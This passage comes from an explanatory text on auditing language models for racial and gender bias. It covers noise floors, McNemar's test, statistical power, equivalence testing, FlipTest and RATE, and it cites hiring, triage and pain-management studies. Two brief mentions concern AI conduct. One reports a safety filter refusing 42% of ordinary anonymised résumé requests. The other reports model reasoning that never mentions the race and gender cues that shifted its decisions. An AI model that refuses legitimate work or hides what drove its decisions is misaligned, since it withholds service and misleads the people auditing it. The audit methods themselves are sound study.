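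The method did find a gender effect in a set of real biographies. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the evidence for this shift was very strong. But the swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to another, and they were usually so far from zero that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. An employer who used only the final answers would see almost no bias, but ranking people by the model's scores could reveal much more.

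### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

A paraphrase may change the facts as well as the wording. If "I have had some chest pain" becomes "I keep having chest pain", a doctor might reasonably treat the patient as more urgent. A model that does the same has responded to a real difference, but its response is included in the baseline as noise. The baseline is then too high, and the test may miss a real gender effect.

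Yang and colleagues accept this objection. They say that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to keep its meaning, and that a test that finds no difference shows only that the swap's effect can't be distinguished from the paraphrase's. The auditor can't conclude from such a result that the swap has no effect.

Some edits are much less likely than others to change a prompt's meaning, so they can serve as baselines for the model's ordinary instability. An auditor testing names can replace Emily with Allison before trying Lakisha, and one testing gender can change a patient's age from 28 to 29. Rerunning the unchanged prompt avoids any change in meaning, but it doesn't measure the model's sensitivity to wording. Reporting several baselines shows whether the conclusion depends on which one the auditor uses.

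A baseline for the size of a change also leaves out its direction. Suppose that rewording an application and swapping the applicant's gender each flip 14% of a lender's decisions. The rewordings help some applicants and hurt others, but every flip from the gender swap goes against the woman. The swap has revealed serious discrimination even though its flip rate is no higher than the baseline.

### Flip rate and direction

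Random variation adds flips without favouring either group, because a model whose decisions vary at random is as likely to reject one of two otherwise identical applicants as the other.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out how noise and bias combine in the flip rate. If a model answers "yes" to a case with probability p, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero if the model always gives the same answer and reaches 50% when p is one half. Now suppose that the probability is p for a woman and q for a man with the same case. The expected flip rate is

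½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first part is the average of the two noise floors. The second part is what the bias adds, and squaring makes a small number much smaller. Suppose a model approves a woman's application 50% of the time and an otherwise identical man's 60% of the time. The floors are 50% and 48%, and the bias adds 1 percentage point to their average of 49%. The flip rate is therefore 50%, the same as the woman's own floor, so an auditor would struggle to notice anything wrong.

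The direction of the flips shows the bias. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would approve only the man in about 300 and only the woman in about 200. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a flip rate within the noise floor is not evidence of fairness.

The flip rate, which ignores the direction of a change, also hid most of the effect of the language note in the experiment by Aljohani and colleagues. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that a patient needed an interpreter changed 26% of its ratings, compared with 19% for the note about speaking English. But the English note lowered the urgency in 14.2% of ratings and raised it in 4.8%, while the interpreter note raised it in 17.1% and lowered it in 8.8%.

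A test of direction can also miss real effects, because opposite biases can cancel out, as those favoring men and those favoring women did in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. An auditor therefore needs both the flip rate and the direction, and should also check the direction within each type of job.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether flips favour one group. It uses only the *discordant pairs*, those whose two inputs received different decisions, because pairs in which both applicants succeed or both fail provide no evidence of which group the model favours.

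Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White applicant gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black applicant does. If the name makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so b and c should be about the same. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 makes a false positive slightly less likely, which matters when there are few discordant pairs. A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

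Gao and colleagues tested 24,024 pairs on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. It chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and the statistic is

(510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance could not plausibly produce this result, even though 94% of the pairs received the same decision twice. The gap is also close to the one Kline and colleagues found among real employers.

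The statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, so an audit has to report the size of the gap separately. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, a larger gap than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but its statistic is lower, at about 143. It had 3,643 discordant pairs, and this larger number of flips in both directions makes the difference less certain.

McNemar's test requires independent pairs, but Gao and colleagues used each job advertisement in four pairs, so a model's response to an unusual advertisement could count four times. They therefore resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo.

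The two applications in a pair must also match in everything except the name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* describes a mistake in one of its side experiments, where the schedule for assigning names happened to put Black names on weaker applications. Black names seemed to lower model ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the penalty fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

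### A reversal in newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models in the study by Gao and colleagues that favoured White applicants. Of the other 13, all released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, the later GPT-4o-mini favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, later still, showed no detectable gap.

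Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results significantly favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku, and the other two had no significant gap.

There is good evidence, from 13 models made by eight companies, that newer models don't penalise Black names in this task. The evidence for a change over time is much weaker because it depends on one model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias caused the reversal, but they did not test this. They also signalled race only through names, and other cues can give the opposite result.

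### Gender in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 patient records from a Boston emergency department, gave each patient an invented first name, and made a second version of each record with the gender and name changed. Five models assigned each version an urgency level from 1 to 5. The level differed between the two versions for 9.9% to 43.8% of patients, depending on the model. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to treat anything up to 5% as random variation, so they concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender.

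A fixed threshold of 5% is hard to defend because measured noise floors vary between decisions and between models. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each through a program that uses a language model to make a series of decisions about a patient. On their main model, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a question for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the developer nor the known size of a model predicted it.

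Four of the five flip rates in the triage study fall within that range. That alone can't show they are noise, because the models and tasks differ, and five urgency levels allow more ways for answers to differ than a yes-or-no decision. Young and Matthews also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word selection is, to zero. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer became perfectly consistent. A model on a commercial service still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons, because such services process requests in varying groups, which can slightly change the arithmetic.

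Young and Matthews reran unchanged prompts on only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and two of 499 ratings changed. They ran this check through a different service from the one they used for the main experiment. Another part of their study can serve as a rough baseline for noise in all five models. They removed the name, age and gender from every case and made the pronouns neutral. This should have left the two versions of each case identical, so any remaining flips should be noise.

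| Model | Flip rate, gender swapped | Flip rate, details removed | Flips against women per flip against men, gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

A flip against women means that the model rated the woman as less urgent than an otherwise identical man. With the patient's details included, DeepSeek made about 765 flips against women and 356 against men, a net gap of 4.4 percentage points. For chest pain, it made 91 flips against women and 10 against men. When the researchers removed the details, the overall ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell to exactly 1.00. The total flip rate was almost the same with and without the details, so an auditor who looked only at this rate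 might conclude that gender had no effect on the model's ratings.

Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but most of its flips cancelled out, leaving a net gap of less than 2 points against men. Ranking the models by flip rate would have made Nemotron look the most biased and put DeepSeek in the middle. Gemini's flip rate differed greatly between the swapped and stripped versions, which suggests it did respond to the patient's details, with a moderate tilt against women.

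The stripped cases are an imperfect baseline because they omit age, which matters in medicine. Without it, a model may be less certain and flip more often, as probably happened with Nemotron. Rerunning the original cases on each model would have been a better control. In another comparison, replacing a patient's name with one of the same gender and race flipped 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, almost equally in both directions.

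### Sample size and repeated tests

Noise also determines how large an audit needs to be. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. If f is the flip rate and n is the number of independent pairs, the smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(f / n)

With a flip rate of 10%, an audit of 100 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 percentage points or more. Detecting a 2-point gap, like the one in GPT-3.5-turbo, takes about 2,000 pairs. With a flip rate of 40%, detecting the same gap takes about 8,000.

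Auditors can reduce the noise by running each prompt several times and taking the majority answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues removed 39% of the noise floor by voting over five runs. But the audit then measures a system that votes, and an employer who runs the model once per applicant would get noisier results. Reruns also don't replace new cases, because a hundred answers about one patient reveal little about how the model responds to other patients.

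Testing many groups or models makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tested 14 unbiased models, each at the 5% level, there would be about an even chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a finding of bias in any of the 14 would require a p-value below 0.36%. In the study by Gao and colleagues, nine models favoured Black applicants, but the results for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, do not meet this threshold.

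The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, made 18 comparisons and chose Bonferroni instead, because each comparison could lead to a separate accusation of bias. Bonferroni is sensible for an auditor who names companies, but an auditor looking for problems to investigate further may prefer to accept some false alarms, since a stricter correction also hides more real effects.

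### No detected bias in pain treatment

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), Young and Matthews, who also wrote the triage study, tested whether models undertreat minority patients' pain, as doctors often have. They began with four models and six cases drafted with a language model's help. They then ran a larger study of 17 models in 24 configurations, adding 50 clinician-written cases and collecting 58,080 responses. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, identified by either a label or a name. The researchers compared every version with the White man.

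None of the 1,386 comparisons in that study was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Before correction, 25 had p-values below 0.05, but chance alone could produce up to 69 on average.

A non-significant result can just mean that the study was too small. An *equivalence test* is more useful. The auditor chooses a margin below which a difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In practice, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely inside the margin.

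By this test, the results for pain ratings are strong. Every difference between patients was within 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point. Young and Matthews set the margin at half of what doctors consider an important change in one patient's pain. They acknowledge that this is generous for comparing groups, so the quarter-point result is more persuasive.

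The results for opioids are weaker. The first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often patients were recommended a strong opioid. With only six cases, even a perfectly consistent difference would arise by chance 3.1% of the time, which is too often to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons. The larger study narrowed the range on the clinician's cases, but could only rule out gaps above about 16 points in how often patients were offered an opioid. In nine of the 17 configurations that handled these cases, the model offered an opioid to the White man at least 95% of the time, which left little room to offer one more often to other patients.

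Six comparisons did remain significant after a narrower correction for the seven comparisons within each set of results. All six favoured Black patients, by at most 0.17 points in pain ratings or 10 percentage points in opioid offers. The study therefore gives no sign of the human pattern of undertreating Black patients, and is good evidence against a large bias in pain ratings. A model could still have a moderate bias in prescribing, or one that appears only in longer medical notes.

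Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from comparisons with one White man, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a small bias against White men. The difference between the two names may itself be due to chance, which is another reason to use more names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used 40 full names, five for each combination of race and gender, and found that leaving out any one of them hardly changed the results.

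### Testing the audit with a planted effect

An audit can also find no bias because its questions supply the answer. In their pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of the four models copied the number every time and the other two usually did, so all patients got nearly the same rating. The researchers removed the number before the main experiment.

A *positive control* guards against this by testing whether the audit detects an effect that it ought to find. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in their medical cases and asked the model whether the patient was male. The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than with a paraphrase. Aljohani and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B that changed few ratings when they added social details. To check that it wasn't ignoring all additions, they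 told it that the child was having a seizure, and it raised the urgency in every case. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a résumé audit that found very little bias by race or gender, first confirmed that its models could recognise better candidates. It criticises other studies for rarely making such checks.

These controls use large, obvious effects. They show that the model uses the relevant text, but a test that detects the model's response to a seizure may still miss a small preference for one group of patients. To find the smallest bias the test can detect, an auditor has to plant biases of known sizes.

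*The Audit Decides the Verdict* did this in a study of hiring, lending and medical triage. Its authors tested five models and planned 36 comparisons between groups, none of which survived correction. They also altered some triage rankings to add an artificial gap between groups and checked whether their analysis recovered it:

| Planted gap, in rank positions | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
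|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected gaps of 0.25 and above. For the two smaller gaps, the interval includes zero, so the analysis could have missed a real bias of that size. This matters because the study was designed to check an earlier finding about charitable aid, in which the largest gap in rankings was 0.067 positions.

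The researchers therefore used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.067. Their original hiring data were too imprecise to pass it, so they collected 12,000 more ranked applications. With the new data, they could rule out a penalty against Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. They did not collect more rankings for lending and triage, where the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. A penalty as large as the published one could still exist in either.

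## Unrealistic inputs and ways to build better ones

A difference in outputs can be well above the noise floor and still come from an input the model would never receive in use. Critics who call a test unrealistic may mean that the edited case could not exist, like a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience, or that it could exist but hardly resembles the cases the model usually receives. Or they may find the applicant realistic but not the task, because the prompt names no employer, describes no job and sets no limit on how many people the model can choose.

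### A pregnant patient recorded as a man

Suppose a hospital uses a model to rate how urgently patients need care, and an auditor swaps the sex in every record. One record describes a 31-year-old woman who is 34 weeks pregnant and has a severe headache and blurred vision. The model rates her as urgent because these can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The swapped record describes a man who is 34 weeks pregnant. The model may treat "man" as an error and keep the urgent rating, or it may disregard the pregnancy and give the lower rating it would give most people with a headache. The lower rating would count as a flip, but it would show how the model handles contradictory records rather than how it treats men.

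If 5 of 100 records mention a pregnancy and all 5 flip, the audit will report a flip rate of 5%, even if the model gives both records in every other pair the same rating. Checking the direction of the flips won't expose the mistake, because all five go against the man. The auditor could delete the pregnancy too, but that removes the medical reason for the rating. It is better to leave these records out and limit the conclusion to conditions that patients of either sex can have.

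A transgender man can be pregnant, though, and the hospital has to treat him safely. A record written for him, with the details a real one would contain, is a fair test, and a model that ignores his pregnancy fails it. That result is about transgender patients, so the auditor should report it separately instead of averaging it into a general effect of sex.

### Applicants unlike those in the records

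Suppose everyone listed as retired in a bank's training records is over 55, and an auditor changes a retired applicant's age from 70 to 25. Training fits a model to the cases in those records, which include no retired 25-year-olds, so it doesn't settle how the model should treat one. One model might approve her because of her steady pension, and another might reject her because of her age. The two models could make the same decision about every applicant in the records, yet only the first would pass this flip test. The result therefore predicts little about the bank's ordinary decisions.

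Rarity alone doesn't make a test unfair. A soldier who retires injured at 25 may well apply for a loan, and she deserves a fair decision even if few people resemble her. Dropping every unusual combination would also remove people who are especially likely to face discrimination, such as a woman applying for a job in a trade where few women work. The auditor can keep such cases if the claim is about people like them, but should weight them by how often they occur if the claim is about the bank's decisions in general.

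### FlipTest

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, try to avoid unusual inputs altogether. Instead of changing a woman's recorded sex, their method compares her with a plausible male counterpart, who may differ from her in several features at once. It needs a sample of people from each group and black-box access to the model:

1. Choose a cost function c(x, x′), which measures how different two people are.
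2. Match the women to the men so that the average cost is as low as possible, using every man once.
3. Run the model on each woman and on her counterpart.
4. Collect the women whose decision differs from their counterpart's. These women form the *flipset*.
5. Compare the features of the women in the flipset with those of their counterparts.

The second step is an *optimal transport* problem, so called because it amounts to moving one group onto the other as cheaply as possible. If f(x) is the man matched with woman x, and there are n women and n men, the method looks for the matching that minimises

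(1/n) Σ c(x, f(x))

Black and colleagues match people so that the total squared L1 distance is as small as possible. For each pair, this distance is the sum of the differences in all the features, squared. Suppose experience is the only feature, two women have 2 and 6 years of it, and two men have 5 and 9. Matching 2 with 5 and 6 with 9 gives a total of 3² + 3² = 18. Matching 6 with 5 leaves 2 with 9, which gives 1² + 7² = 50. The method therefore matches the more experienced woman with the more experienced man, even though the other man's experience is closer to hers.

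An exact matching takes too long to compute for large samples, covers only the people in the sample, and can change drastically when the sample does. Black and colleagues therefore approximate it with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a woman's features into a man's. The discriminator D scores how artificial the result looks beside real men. The generator learns to minimise

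(1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x))

The first term penalises counterparts who don't look like real men, and the second penalises those who are too different from the woman. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A counterpart is an invented person, but their combination of features should be typical of the other group.

The flipset has two parts. If 1 means "hire", the *positive flipset* contains the women the model hires but whose counterparts it rejects, and the *negative flipset* contains the women it rejects but whose counterparts it hires. For each part, a *transparency report* ranks the features by the average difference between the women and their counterparts, and separately by how consistently the difference goes in the same direction.

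### Hair length and work experience

The method's main illustration uses invented applicants with two features, hair length and work experience. Black and colleagues trained a hiring model on them with a technique meant to equalise the hiring rates of men and women. The model doesn't receive the applicant's sex, so swapping a sex label can't change any decision. Among new applicants, it hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

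FlipTest nevertheless found 1,215 women whom the model hired while rejecting their counterparts, and 715 in the opposite position. With an exact matching, the difference between these two numbers would equal the difference in hires, roughly 300. Here it is 500, so the GAN's imprecision explains some of the imbalance. That imprecision is unlikely to explain the flipsets themselves, which contain 12% and 7% of the women. When the researchers mapped a population onto itself, where a perfect method would find no flips, each flipset contained about 3%, even with a model chosen to exaggerate errors.

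The transparency report gives a likely reason for the flips. The women in the positive flipset had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than their counterparts' and 0.6 standard deviations less experience. The model's weights were 1.4 for hair and 1.2 for experience, so the difference in hair added about 2.2 to their scores and the difference in experience subtracted about 0.7. The women in the negative flipset had slightly longer hair than their counterparts but 1.3 standard deviations less experience, which lowered their scores more than their hair raised them.

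An employer could probably defend a preference for experience, but not one for long hair. The women in the negative flipset also had shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The model had brought the two hiring rates closer by favoring long hair, a typically female feature, but this did little for women with short hair.

### The Chicago case study

Black and colleagues also tested FlipTest on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, arrest data that the city used to estimate who might become involved in a shooting. They deliberately built a biased classifier to see whether the method would find the problem. It marked a person as high risk if

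−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65

with both features rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Narcotics arrests were correlated with race and arguably a poor guide to violence.

Of the 3,683 Black people the classifier marked as high risk, 1,290 (35%) had white counterparts it marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low risk, only four had high-risk white counterparts. Narcotics arrests ranked first in both lists in the transparency report, so the method found the planted bias. This was an easy test, because the bias was large and the classifier used only two features.

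The researchers then restricted the comparison to people whom the city's own score rated as high risk. This time, 102 Black people marked as low risk had white counterparts marked as high risk. The white people in this group were all quite young, while the Black people's ages varied more, so the matching had to pair some older Black people with younger white ones. Because the classifier treats youth as a risk, these age gaps might make it look biased against white people.

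### What FlipTest gives up

FlipTest changes many features together, unlike an attribute swap, so it can't identify which one caused a flip. Black and colleagues accept this and treat the flipsets and transparency report as a starting point for investigation. In the hair example, they could confirm the explanation only by looking at the model's weights. An auditor with black-box access could instead change hair length alone and see whether the decision changes.

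The results also depend on what counts as similar. Measuring experience in months instead of years makes it twelve times as important in the matching unless the auditor rescales it. And the matching adjusts for any difference between the groups, whether or not that difference should justify different decisions.

Another of the researchers' examples illustrates that last choice. People in one invented group have three prior arrests on average, and people in the other have one. A model marks everyone with no arrests as low risk and everyone with two or more as high risk, and decides at random for people with exactly one. A label swap would reveal only the randomness. With 10,000 people in each group, FlipTest found 2,572 in the first group whom the model marked as high risk while marking their counterparts as low risk, and none for whom the reverse was true. The label swap gives the more useful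 answer if arrests are a sound measure of risk, but FlipTest does if the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour.

Unlike counterfactual fairness, FlipTest needs no equations linking the attribute to other features. On one set of law school data, the two methods produced flipsets of similar size, 835 and 811. But FlipTest works on tabular data. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two résumés, so an auditor of a language model would have to choose a measure before using it.

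### When the task is too bare

Matching people more carefully doesn't help if the task is unlike anything the model does in use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three artificial tests of gender stereotypes with three more realistic tasks. One artificial test measured whether a model was more likely to continue "accountant is" with a male or a female word. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English.

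Among the seven models tested, the least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship between the two kinds of test. Results on the realistic tasks also mostly disagreed with one another, so a realistic test of bedtime stories can't replace a test of hiring.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined the same problem in hiring. Earlier experiments had found that a short instruction not to discriminate practically eliminated racial and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks took information technology résumés from one of those experiments and varied the candidate's name and pronouns. They used four instructions against bias and averaged the results.

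With the simple prompts, the gaps were under 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no.

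Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the measurable gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Average gaps across settings reached 12 points, and gaps for single combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. A search of the models' written reasoning found no mention of race or gender.

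Meta's careers page includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted these phrases and found gaps of similar size. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used details from General Motors and Palantir. One company's wording is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gaps, but these tests don't identify the cause.

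Part of the answer may be that the simple test left little room for a gap. The open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates with the simple prompt, and far fewer of them in some cases with the realistic one:

| Model | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% |
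| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% |

Mistral's acceptance rate fell by more than half, which put many more candidates near the cut-off, where a preference can change the decision. A test can also be too strict. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the usual 10% instruction, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition.

### College affiliations

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line to each résumé saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing from the same two cities. When the prompt included Meta's details, the open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

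These résumés describe people who could easily exist, and the edit changes only one line. But the researchers acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region and academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college, so replacing it with Emory changes what the résumé suggests about the candidate's sex. The researchers base their argument that the models responded to race mainly on the results of altering the models' internal processing.

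### Editing the model instead of the prompt

As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponded to race, and another for gender, and neutralised both:

1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios about people from each group and averaged the activations for each group.
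2. They subtracted one average from the other and adjusted for how much each number normally varies. This gave a direction u, scaled to length 1, that separates the groups.
3. They found the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to the midpoint.

The last step replaces v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. If one group averages 2 along this direction and the other averages 4, the midpoint is 3. The edit then gives every activation the value 3 along that direction and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

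The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction in scenarios unrelated to colleges. This supports their view that the models were responding to race in that experiment, which an auditor couldn't have learned from the outputs alone.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, it also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias can't explain that whole rise, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes primarily to it. If Black and White candidates start 12 points apart, giving everybody the higher rate raises the overall average by only 6 points, and this average rose by 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in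 general.

Other attempts to remove such a direction have worked less well. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested a related edit on models that recommend books and films, removing the gender component from five layers instead of moving it to a midpoint in every layer. The edit weakened the models' internal representation of gender, but their recommendations for the different gender conditions became less alike. Karvonen and Marks had also found that removing a direction outright could badly damage some models. An employer who edits a model this way still has to test its decisions afterwards.

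### How realistic the realistic prompts were

The prompts contained a lot about Meta's values and very little about the job. A reader objected to this under the researchers' online post about the study, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, and the author who replied called it a fair point. The résumés varied so widely in skills and seniority that most candidates would have been a poor match for any one detailed job description.

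A clear list of requirements might lead a model to rely less on anything else, or it might make the model stricter and widen the gap, as the 10% instruction often did. The experiment shows that a fair result with a bare prompt may not hold with a fuller one, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be at a real employer.

### Tests on other models and résumés

Later studies have mostly found smaller gaps in the same direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused Karvonen and Marks' hiring data to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The racial effects it reported favoured Black candidates by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and the gender effects favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1. These figures exclude any effect where the model openly cited race or gender as a reason. Reusing the data makes this a weaker replication than one with new résumés.

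Gao and colleagues tested models released up to April 2026 on new applicants and 6,007 real job postings. The largest gap in favour of Black applicants was about 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed none. But the models saw only the applicant's profile and each posting's company, job title, location and date. The prompts didn't describe the company's culture or limit the number of interviews. The results suggest that naming a real company isn't enough to produce a 10-point gap, but the study didn't test Karvonen and Marks' fuller prompts on these models.

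The most thorough test of the instructions against bias comes from Japan. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format and wrote every prompt in Japanese. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each résumé under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average on a 10-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, which agrees with Karvonen and Marks' finding that such instructions are unreliable.

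Removing the names eliminated nearly all the gap, but it created an unrealistic input of its own. The software replaced each name with a label for a private person, and GPT-4o's safety filter then refused 42% of the requests. An auditor who dropped the refusals and analysed the rest would be studying an unusual selection of résumés.

Tan and colleagues found bias in a different direction from Karvonen and Marks. The models they tested tended to favour markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The study used real job descriptions from Singapore and résumés with small weaknesses, such as a missing secondary skill, so that a group's markers could raise a score as well as lower it.

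The format of the task can also change the result. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, models preferred women when they compared two CVs, but the preference was negligible when they rated each CV alone. An audit should therefore use the same format as the employer.

### Edits written by language models

Auditors can swap one name for another with a simple search and replace. Rewriting a cover letter in another dialect, or making it sound more confident, usually takes a writer, and auditors increasingly use language models for this, which can produce odd results. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applications, the model that wrote the edits gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. Such a person could exist, but he isn't typical of either group. The researchers used another language model to filter out edits that changed more than intended,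 and they acknowledge that this filter has limits.

Even a sensible rewrite tends to change more than the auditor asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. When they asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, it nearly always corrected spelling mistakes too. If the original has mistakes and the rewrite doesn't, comparing their scores mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling.

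Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The first rewrite changes the attribute, and the second changes it back. The auditor then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Write y for a text that has the attribute, R for the score, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) for rewrites without and with the attribute. The estimated effect for that text is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text that starts without the attribute, the two directions are reversed. RATE averages these differences over many texts.

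Suppose an auditor wants to know how dialect affects a hiring score. An application in standard English with several typing errors scores 60. A language model rewrites it in AAVE and fixes the errors, and the new version scores 62. Comparing the two suggests that AAVE raises the score by 2 points. The language model then rewrites the AAVE version in standard English, and this version scores 67. Both rewrites are free of errors, and comparing them shows that AAVE lowers the score by 5 points.

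Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. In one example, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2.0 for the initial vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. As the researchers added more errors, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

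RATE provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score separately from the attribute.

Both assumptions are doubtful for many fairness audits. If a language model rewrites a man's letter as a woman's, it may add warmer words, and it may add more assertive ones when it changes the letter back. Bohren and colleagues' recommendation letters and Leininger and colleagues' German résumés were both worded differently depending on the sex the name suggested. These unintended changes go in opposite directions, so a second rewrite doesn't cancel them, and the auditor would count the effect of the wording as part of the effect of sex. Simple replacement is safer for changing a name or pronoun.

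The second assumption fails if a model penalizes typing errors more heavily in an application from Lakisha than in one from Emily. That would be serious discrimination, and RATE would not detect it because both rewrites are free of errors. Comparing two rewrites removes one source of confusion, but both texts are unusually polished and may be less like real applications than the original.

### Control and realism

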